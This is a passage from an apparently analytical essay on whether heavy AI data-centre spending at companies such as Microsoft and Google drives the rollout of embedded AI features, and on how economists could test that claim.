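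The main reply to the sceptics is that cloud sales are growing fast and that most customers are not AI laboratories. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026). Microsoft said that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers other than the leading AI laboratories. Hood also told analysts that customers had already contracted to use many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying for most of their useful life, and that the company could slow its purchases if demand weakened.

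The 90% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because Microsoft's $214 billion of cloud revenue includes subscriptions to Office programs. The remaining 10% or so is at least $21 billion, and if the laboratories spent all of it on Azure, they provided about a fifth of Azure's revenue. Other customers would still have provided most of it, but Microsoft will collect the money in its backlog of contracts only if its customers can pay, and OpenAI made up almost half of that backlog in January. However, OpenAI has over 100 million paying users, so at least part of its spending on computing is funded by people who want its product.

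This dispute is about whether the data centres will earn back their cost, and resolving it would not show whether people want embedded features. A bank's use of Azure to detect fraud, for example, is not evidence that people want Copilot in Notepad. In July Nadella alluded to 1873, when a railway boom ended in a financial panic, and said that AI would have its ups and downs too. Many railway investors lost their money, but people kept using the trains. AI companies could likewise go bankrupt even if their customers still wanted features such as email summaries, and they could prosper even if most people ignored those features.

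### Why matching dates do not prove cause

Capital spending and the number of AI features have both risen steeply since 2023, but this doesn't show that the spending led to the features. ChatGPT's success could have persuaded companies both to build data centres and to add AI to their products. The features could also have led to some of the spending, since Microsoft says it buys GPUs partly to meet the growing use of Copilot. An AI announcement shortly before quarterly results is no better evidence that investors drive the rollout, because a company that announces a new feature every two weeks will always have announced one in the fortnight before its results.

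Notion, Strava and Mozilla do not have huge data centres, yet all three have put AI into products that people already used for something else, and Notion and Strava made some of it difficult or impossible to remove. This kind of rollout therefore does not require heavy capital spending. It does not require pressure from shareholders either, because a non-profit foundation owns Mozilla. These companies may have been responding to their users or to their rivals.

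Spending could still affect how hard a company pushes its AI features. To find out, researchers could compare many software companies of similar size on their capital spending relative to revenue and the share of their AI features that are on by default or can't be turned off. If the companies that spent more consistently pushed harder, that would support the critics, though a strong belief in AI might lead companies to do both.

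Finance researchers could use an event study to test whether investors reward new AI features. This method compares a share's movement after an announcement with its usual movement relative to the market. If a company's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market, and they rise 3% on a day when the market rises 1%, the unexplained part is 1.8 percentage points. One such day proves nothing, but an average over several hundred announcements, none made on the same day as financial results, could show whether managers had a reason to expect a reward, though not whether they acted on it.

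Internal documents could provide that evidence. The most persuasive would be a pre-launch plan in which the company gave investors as its reason for launching, together with poor user-test results that it ignored. The regulators in the Microsoft and Meta cases can demand such documents. A single email about investors would be much weaker evidence, since the sender's colleagues may have had other reasons for the launch.

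Unplanned changes in when computing capacity arrives offer another test, because they have little to do with what Office users want. Microsoft lowered its 2026 capex forecast in October because outside suppliers had delivered some capacity late, while its Wisconsin data centre had opened early. If Microsoft relaxed its limits on free Copilot wherever capacity arrived early and tightened them wherever it arrived late, computing supply would be affecting how widely it deploys the feature. If the limits stayed the same, capacity would probably matter much less than the critics suppose.
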